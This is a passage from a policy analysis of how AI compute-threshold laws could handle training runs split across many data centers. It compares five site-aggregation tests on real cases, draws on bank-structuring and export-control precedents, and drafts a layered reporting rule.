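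Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that work on customer identification was moving too slowly to deal with this risk. Seferis and Fist also describe the reporting they need as only partly in place, so their conclusion that detection is probably feasible depends on governments and providers completing it. Even then, the reporting would not cover a company that trains on its own chips, because that company is not a provider's customer.

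### Whether splitting a run defeats the thresholds

In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written for Hyperdimensional soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, AI policy writer Dean Ball argued that training across many sites could make compute thresholds much less useful. Ball was less worried about OpenAI and other leading companies than about other developers, who could hide the scale of their computing by dividing it among many sites. SB 1047's rules on identifying cloud customers would have applied only to customers using enough computing to train a covered model. Ball pointed out that people could learn from such a rule exactly how small to make each part.

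Ball acknowledged that nobody knew whether the technique would work across data centers with different owners, over long distances, or on different types of chips. Later experiments have resolved much of this uncertainty in Ball's favor. Covenant-72B used machines owned by strangers, Core Automation's clusters were about 9,000 miles apart, and Google trained models on a mix of chip generations.

However, no public experiment has combined these features in a run above any of the four legal thresholds. Covenant-72B, the largest of the internet runs, used about 1/20 of the EU's compute threshold and less than 1/200 of the states'. The largest known runs across data centers came from companies such as Google, which regulators were likely to notice anyway. Google's Gemini 2.5 was well above the EU threshold even at the low end of Epoch AI's estimate.

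Kryś and colleagues reply that low-communication training changes how developers can use chips but does not reduce the number they need. The leading companies can adopt any improvement that helps smaller rivals, and they can better afford components such as fast memory, which often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

Later evidence supports Heim and Pilz on who leads, because training runs over the internet are still far smaller than frontier runs. But a developer can be far behind the frontier and still pass a fixed legal threshold. It takes about 29,000 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, which is less than 3% of the capacity of today's largest site. A government that watched only the dozen companies Heim and Pilz describe would therefore miss many developers that could train a model the state laws cover.

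Cost is becoming less of a barrier too. Harned cites a 2024 estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million to $100 million. If computing power per dollar has grown about 1.3-fold a year since then, the same run now costs roughly $40 million to $60 million, which a well-funded startup can afford.

Reinforcement learning may make such runs harder to notice. Transformer cautions that it is easier to spread across data centers than pre-training, so developers may not need the large facilities and new fiber that Heim and Pilz expect governments to see. The state laws explicitly count reinforcement learning, and the EU guidelines count all computing that updates the parameters, so the legal duty still applies to runs without these physical signs.

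Ball's older objection to compute thresholds is harder to answer, and it applies even when a run isn't split. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies, including small ones. Raising the threshold to exempt them would also exempt capable models that developers have learned to train with less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in late 2024 now takes about 1.1 × 10^25. A developer could train such a model at a single site and stay far below the threshold in all three states, but it would still have to notify the European Commission if it planned to offer the model in the EU.

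## Aggregation rules tested on the cases

Under the EU and state laws, a regulator's only record of the hardware is what the developer provides. A government that wants an independent record has to count sites, and then needs an aggregation rule to decide which ones to add together.

### Five ways to add sites together

The laws and proposals so far suggest five tests, though most leave out details that would decide real cases. More precise versions could read as follows:

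- Proximity: buildings count as one site if they are less than 10 kilometers apart. The distance is Epoch AI's rule of thumb, although Epoch AI also requires a shared owner or operator.
- Network speed: sites count together if a chain of links connects them and every link in the chain can carry more than 300 gigabits per second, adding up parallel channels. The figure comes from the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal.
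- Common control: sites count together if the same company owns or operates them, either directly or through affiliates. Two companies are affiliates if one owns at least half of the other or a third company owns at least half of both.
- Same run: sites count together if they update the parameters of the same model or generate private training data for it, regardless of who owns them.
- Organization's total: the regulator adds up all the AI chips that an organization and its affiliates own or rent, wherever they are.

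The 50% ownership threshold for affiliates has a precedent in export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company at least 50% owned by one or more of them.

Common control and the organization's total often give the same result, but common control combines whole sites, including chips that the owner rents to others. The organization's total counts chips by who uses them as well as who owns them, so a developer that rents a third of a data center adds only that third.

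### The tests applied to five cases

The table shows whether each test would combine the sites in five cases. The first case is the hypothetical US company with three data centers, and the other four are real.

| Test | Three sites of 40,000 H100s | Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses | Google's Decoupled DiLoCo run | Core Automation | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | No: different states | No: about 1,130 km apart | No: four US regions | No: about 9,000 miles apart | Only by chance: contributors chose their own locations |
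| Network speed | Only if fast links join them | Yes: network of up to 400 Tbit/s | No: run used 2 to 5 Gbit/s | No: 25 Gbit/s | No: roughly 1 to 4 Gbit/s |
| Common control | Yes: one owner | Yes: Microsoft | Yes: Google | Unclear: the company may have rented the clusters | No: independent owners |
| Same run | Yes, while they train one model | Only for a run that uses both, and Microsoft has named none | Yes | Yes | Yes |
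| Organization's total | Yes: 120,000 H100s | Yes for Microsoft; a customer counts only what it rents | Yes: Google | Yes, whether it owned or rented them | No: Covenant AI neither owned nor rented the machines |

A "yes" means only that a regulator would add the sites together. The total must still pass a threshold, and in some of these cases it would not. The small runs matter because a developer could use the same methods at much larger sites.

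#### Distance and network speed

A proximity rule would not combine the data centers in any of the five cases, but a regulator still needs one to define a single site. Without it, Meta could list each building of its Prometheus cluster separately. Kryś and colleagues, who sort training by the number of parties and locations, found no example of many parties training one model in one place. But many unrelated companies keep chips in the same building or district, and a rule based on distance alone would count them all as one site.

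The speed test works for Microsoft's campuses but misses every run in the table that used low-communication training. Google's case also depends on whether the regulator measures the link speed the run used or the installed capacity. Google may well own faster links between the same regions, and a test of installed capacity would then combine the sites because of links the run did not use.

Lowering the bandwidth figure would not fix the test. Even the draft treaty's lower figure would have missed Core Automation, whose connection equals that figure but doesn't exceed it. The figure would have to drop to about 0.3 gigabits per second to cover INTELLECT-1. Most data centers have a faster internet connection than that, and the test follows chains of links, so it would combine nearly all of them into one worldwide cluster.

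#### Ownership and use

The remaining tests differ mainly when the developer does not own the chips. Suppose one developer rents all three sites in the example, each from a different cloud company that owns it. A common-control test would count them as three separate sites. The organization's total would still be 120,000 H100s, because that total includes rented chips.

Of the five tests, only the same-run test groups the machines that trained Covenant-72B, because all that linked them was training the same model. The machines had different owners and slow connections, and Covenant AI had no right to use one whose owner decided to leave. The same-run test is therefore the most accurate of the five, but a regulator can apply it only after learning that the run exists.

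The same-run test may give no answer for Microsoft's campuses, because outsiders don't know whether any model has used both. The common-control and organization-total rules don't require that information, but they measure how much capacity a company could use for a run, which may be far more than it does use.

### What the broader tests cost

A common-control rule would count many sites that have nothing to do with training. A company might run chatbots from 500 small sites close to its users, each with 250 H100s. The total would be 125,000, slightly more than the three-site company has. If the rule covered all of a company's data centers, it would also count buildings that only store files. Counting only AI chips would exclude the storage but not the chatbot sites, because chips that run a finished model can usually train one too.

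A minimum site size would exclude the small chatbot sites, but it would also create a place to hide. To perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilization, a developer needs about 32,500 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or 16,200 in 8-bit arithmetic. If it kept every site just below the minimum, it would need this many sites:

| Minimum site size (H100-equivalents) | Sites needed, 8-bit | Sites needed, 16-bit | Racks of GB200 chips at the minimum |
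|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 65 | 130 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 33 | 65 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 33 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 7 | 28 |

Google's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo used up to 16 replicas, so with a minimum of 1,000, a developer would need only slightly more sites than Google has used in published tests. A minimum of 500 would require about twice as many sites. By the rough scaling formula from Google's earlier DiLoCo experiments, a model trained on 33 sites would also need more than twice the compute to match one trained at a single site. But a low minimum would be burdensome, as the last column shows, because three racks of current chips in a back room would count as a site.

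The same-run test has a timing problem because a company can register a site before deciding what to train there. In the Federal Register, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly notices to account for changing plans. A notice due on April 15 would have covered everything planned until October 15, and the company would have had to confirm for seven quarters afterwards that it had nothing new to report. But if the three-site company decided on May 1 to link its data centers and started training immediately, it would pass 10^26 operations around May 25, seven weeks before the next notice was due. Decoupled DiLoCo makes the timing harder still, since sites can join in the middle of a run.

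When chips are rented, it is unclear who should report them, because the owner may not know what the customer is training and the customer may not know exactly what hardware it is using. If both report, the government could count the same chips twice. In the example with three cloud companies, its records would show 240,000 H100s when only 120,000 exist, unless both sets of reports identified the sites in the same way.

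### How banks add up transactions

The *Aggregation* section of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires a bank to treat cash transactions that are each too small to report as one transaction if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and total more than $10,000 in one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution, so a customer who deposits $6,000 in cash at one branch and $5,000 at another on the same day has made a reportable deposit of $11,000 if the bank knows about both.

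A similar rule for computing would require a cloud company to add up what each customer rents across all the company's data centers. The words "on behalf of" would also help when a developer rents through several companies, because the computing would be totaled for whoever benefits from it.

Banks face the common control problem too, since one person can own several businesses. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from the Treasury's financial crime office, presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent, so a bank should not combine their transactions merely because they have the same owner. The bank can reject that presumption if, for example, the businesses share employees and an address, or one repeatedly pays the other's expenses.

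The FinCEN approach would be a good way to narrow common control. A regulator could presume that two AI companies with the same majority owner are separate, then combine them if the same engineers schedule both sets of chips or the companies move unfinished models between them. But the regulator would need to know these facts first. A bank learns them through years of ordinary business with a customer, while a government office would have to ask. A fixed 50% rule is easier to apply at registration, and the regulator could use the FinCEN approach for companies that object to the result.

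In another ruling, FinCEN considered a financial company whose two agents had each handled a transaction without knowing about the other. The company knew about both transactions, so it had to combine them. The coordinator of a multi-site run is in a similar position. Each of Covenant-72B's contributors knew about one machine, but Covenant AI could see every accepted update. It therefore makes sense to put the duty to aggregate on the coordinator.

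Bank law adds transactions together regardless of anyone's motives, but it also bans structuring, which depends on intent. The *Structured transactions* section of the Code of Federal Regulations prohibits splitting a transaction to evade a report, including among several banks. According to *Appendix G*, guidance from the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, the amounts need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank. Under the same guidance, a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday has not necessarily done anything wrong.

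A ban on compute structuring would help against a developer that split a training run to stay hidden, but it can't replace an aggregation rule, because most companies that train across several sites are not trying to evade anything.

The bank analogy has other limits. Money adds up whatever its owner does with it, but two sites amount to one larger training facility only if someone makes them work together. A deposit happens on a particular day, while chips stay in place and can join a training run months after registration, so a daily total would mean little. Most importantly, a bank reports on its customer and usually has no reason to conceal the deposits, whereas a developer that lists its own training sites is reporting on itself and may have a reason to conceal some.

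### How the Diffusion Rule added up chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, is a closer precedent because it counted AI chips. It was meant to keep the largest clusters in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories, and it limited how many advanced chips companies could send elsewhere. The rule measured chips in total processing performance, a speed-times-bits rating like the draft treaty's. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limits convert roughly as follows:

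| Limit | What the rule added up | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a license | One buyer's chips from all suppliers in a calendar year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | All licensed chips in one country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Approved national company, early 2025 | One company's chips in one country | 40,000 |
| Approved national company, 2027 | One company's chips in one country | 320,000 |

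A supplier could not know what a buyer had ordered elsewhere, so the limit on small orders required the buyer to certify that its purchases from all suppliers stayed within the limit. Cloud companies still have this problem, and a developer that rents from several of them could certify its total in the same way.

Companies from the allied countries could apply for a universal authorization, with limits based on the total chips of the company and all its parents and subsidiaries. A US company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s could have put at most 500,000 outside the United States. Of those, at most 250,000 could have been outside the allied countries, with no more than 70,000 in any single non-allied country.

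*Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* of the Code of Federal Regulations also required each approved company to report its chips to the government, facility by facility, every February and August. So US officials have already worked out the details of a company-wide total with a list of sites.

The rule's country limits had the same weakness as site thresholds, on a larger scale. BIS set the limits for approved national companies about a year behind the cluster size it thought necessary for the most advanced models. But a company approved in three countries could have put 40,000 H100s in each and linked them, giving it the same 120,000 chips as the company with sites in three US states.

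BIS partly closed this gap with a separate rule that barred approved companies from training an advanced closed model "in whole or in part" outside the allied countries without permission. An advanced model was generally one that took at least 10^26 operations to train, although the rule exempted models less capable than the best openly published one. A data center that trained a single DiLoCo replica would have done part of the training, so the ban would have applied regardless of the center's size or network speed. In effect, BIS combined an organization's total with a same-run test.

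The rule also dealt with divided ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that different parties may own the building, own the chips, provide security and use the computing power. The chip owner had to apply and name the others if it could not vouch for everything itself. Any other company that operated the chips also needed an authorization.

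The rule has several weaknesses as a model for domestic reporting. BIS could enforce it by refusing the next shipment, but a government has no such leverage over chips already in the country. The company-wide total covered only chips a company owned, so a developer that rented all its chips would have had a total of zero. And because the limits were based on where chips were located, regulators could not use them to tell which chips worked on the same model.

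There is no evidence of how well the rule would have worked either. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department announced the rule's rescission and stopped enforcement on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. But the department did not formally repeal the rule, and the text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026. Pillsbury, another law firm, explains that Congress's auditors found the department had not taken the required steps. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the department withdrew a later draft rule on worldwide chip exports in March 2026.

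### A layered rule

No single test is enough, but three of them can make up for each other's weaknesses. Proximity can define a site, the organization's total can show which companies have enough chips for a large run, and the same-run test can identify the sites that took part. Network speed is useful to record but is a poor condition for adding sites together. A rule combining the three tests is an inference from the five cases, and nobody has tested it.

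The thresholds should be consistent with each other. A company-wide threshold of 16,000 H100-equivalents would cover any run of 10^26 operations that a developer completed within 90 days at 40% utilization, even in 8-bit arithmetic. The Diffusion Rule used almost the same figure. It required exporters to send BIS a certification above about 16,000 H100s, even for buyers in allied countries. A minimum site size of 500 H100-equivalents would keep most small sites out of the company total, and a developer with 16,000 would need at least 33 sites to keep every site below that minimum.

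A rule should count the average number of chips a company rents over a period, instead of setting a minimum rental length. The three-site run passes 10^26 operations in 24 days, so a rule that counted only rentals of a month or more would exclude chips rented only for that run. Averaged over 90 days, 120,000 chips rented for 24 days count as 32,000, which is twice the company threshold.

The wording could be:

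1. Facility record. The operator of a site with AI chips totaling at least 500 H100-equivalents shall register its location, its computing capacity and the speed of its outside network links. The operator shall also name the owners of the chips and every customer that used an average of at least 500 H100-equivalents there over any 90 days. Buildings less than 10 kilometers apart with the same operator are one site.
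2. Company total. An organization shall report if it and its affiliates own or rent AI chips totaling more than 16,000 H100-equivalents, wherever the chips are. Rented chips count at their highest average over any 90 days. Sites with fewer than 500 H100-equivalents do not count. The report shall list the chips at each site by registration number, if the site has one, and state whether the organization owns or rents them.
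3. Run list. Anyone who coordinates the training of a model that they expect to use more than 10^26 operations shall, before training begins, list every site they expect to take part, regardless of its size, owner or network speed. They shall report each additional site within seven days, and the operations performed at each site within 30 days after training ends.
4. Splitting. No one shall divide chips, rental contracts or a training run for the purpose of evading these duties.

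Three terms need definitions:

- An H100-equivalent is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each input, without sparsity, divided by the same figure for an H100.
- A site takes part in a run if it updates the model's parameters or generates private data for training it.
- To coordinate a run is to decide which machines take part or to operate the system that combines their updates.

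The definition of a coordinator follows Kryś and colleagues, who describe two ways a run can be centralized. One organization can manage the machines, or all the updates can pass through one server. Doing either job makes a company a coordinator, so it could not avoid the duty by leaving the other job to someone else.

#### The rule applied to the cases

The three-site company would register three facilities and report a total of 120,000 H100-equivalents. If it used them for one large run, it would list all three before training began. If cloud companies owned the sites, each would register its own site and name the developer as a customer. The developer would report those chips as rented, and officials could use the registration numbers to match the two sets of records.

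Microsoft would register both campuses and include them in its total. If a large model were trained on both, only the coordinator, which might be Microsoft or a customer such as OpenAI, would have to file the list. Officials would learn from the list whether a single run had used both sites.

Google would also have to report its total, but the Decoupled DiLoCo run was far too small to require a list. The same is true of Core Automation's run, since a 32-billion-parameter model would need more than 500 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. The company's total would depend on the size of its clusters, which is unknown.

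None of the reporting duties would apply to Covenant-72B. Each contributor's machine was far below the minimum site size, Covenant AI had no chips to count, and the run was much too small to require a list. This seems acceptable for a run of that size. If a similar network reached 10^26 operations, Covenant AI would have to file a list, but it might know only account numbers for many of the machines. The rule would have to either accept the best information the coordinator could reasonably collect or ban open participation in large runs.

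#### Remaining gaps

The developer supplies everything in the run list, but a regulator could check it against the facility records by comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues describe this kind of check as one way to find undeclared work in known data centers. In 90 days at 40% utilization, the three-site company could perform about 3.7 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. If it listed one run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, officials could ask what the chips did the rest of the time. The company could reply that they were answering customers' questions, and officials could not tell from the facility records whether that was true.

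Better evidence would require access to the machines or to the cloud companies' data. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. But an aggregation rule matters most when a developer spreads training over several providers or tries to disguise it. The classifiers are less accurate in the first case, and researchers have not systematically tested them in the second.

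Foreign sites are another gap. A US developer would have to include them in its total and its run lists, but their operators would not have to register with the US government, so officials would have no second record to check against the developer's. A foreign developer that used only foreign sites would report nothing. The rule also fails if a future network runs without a coordinator, because there would be nobody to file the list.

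The thresholds would also need regular revision. About 6,400 of Nvidia's GB200 chips would give a company 16,000 H100-equivalents, and each new generation would bring smaller companies above the threshold. If governments later cared only about runs of 10^27 operations, they could multiply both capacity thresholds by ten. A developer trying to hide would still need at least 33 sites, but the smallest registered site would have about 28 racks instead of three.

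#### The case against adopting it

Critics could argue that the first two duties would collect a lot of information about companies that have done nothing relevant and very little about those that intend to hide. Honest developers already have to follow the run thresholds in state and EU law, and officials can ask them which sites they used. A developer willing to break those laws could also file a false list, use foreign data centers or buy chips through companies that don't appear to be connected. No public evidence shows that anyone has yet divided a large run to avoid a threshold.

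Operators of ordinary data centers would have to track their customers and file reports, perhaps for only a few racks. A central list of sites, capacities and customers would also be valuable to foreign spies and criminals. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have treated companies' answers as confidential, but hackers could still steal them. A less burdensome alternative would be to survey the dozen or so companies that Heim and Pilz consider capable of frontier training, as the department did with AI developers in January 2024.

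This argument is strong against the low minimum site size. A minimum of 500 H100-equivalents would produce a large record, mostly of sites that never take part in a large run. The argument is weaker against the company total, because a survey of the best-known companies would miss a startup that rents 30,000 H100s from three providers. Those providers would have little reason to help the startup hide, so their records could reveal a false report.

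The run list is the easiest duty to defend because it would apply only to developers that already have to count their operations under the state laws, and they need to know which sites they are using to train the model. A government could start with the run list and add the other two duties if it had enough staff to compare the records. Without the facility records, though, officials would see only what the developer chose to list.
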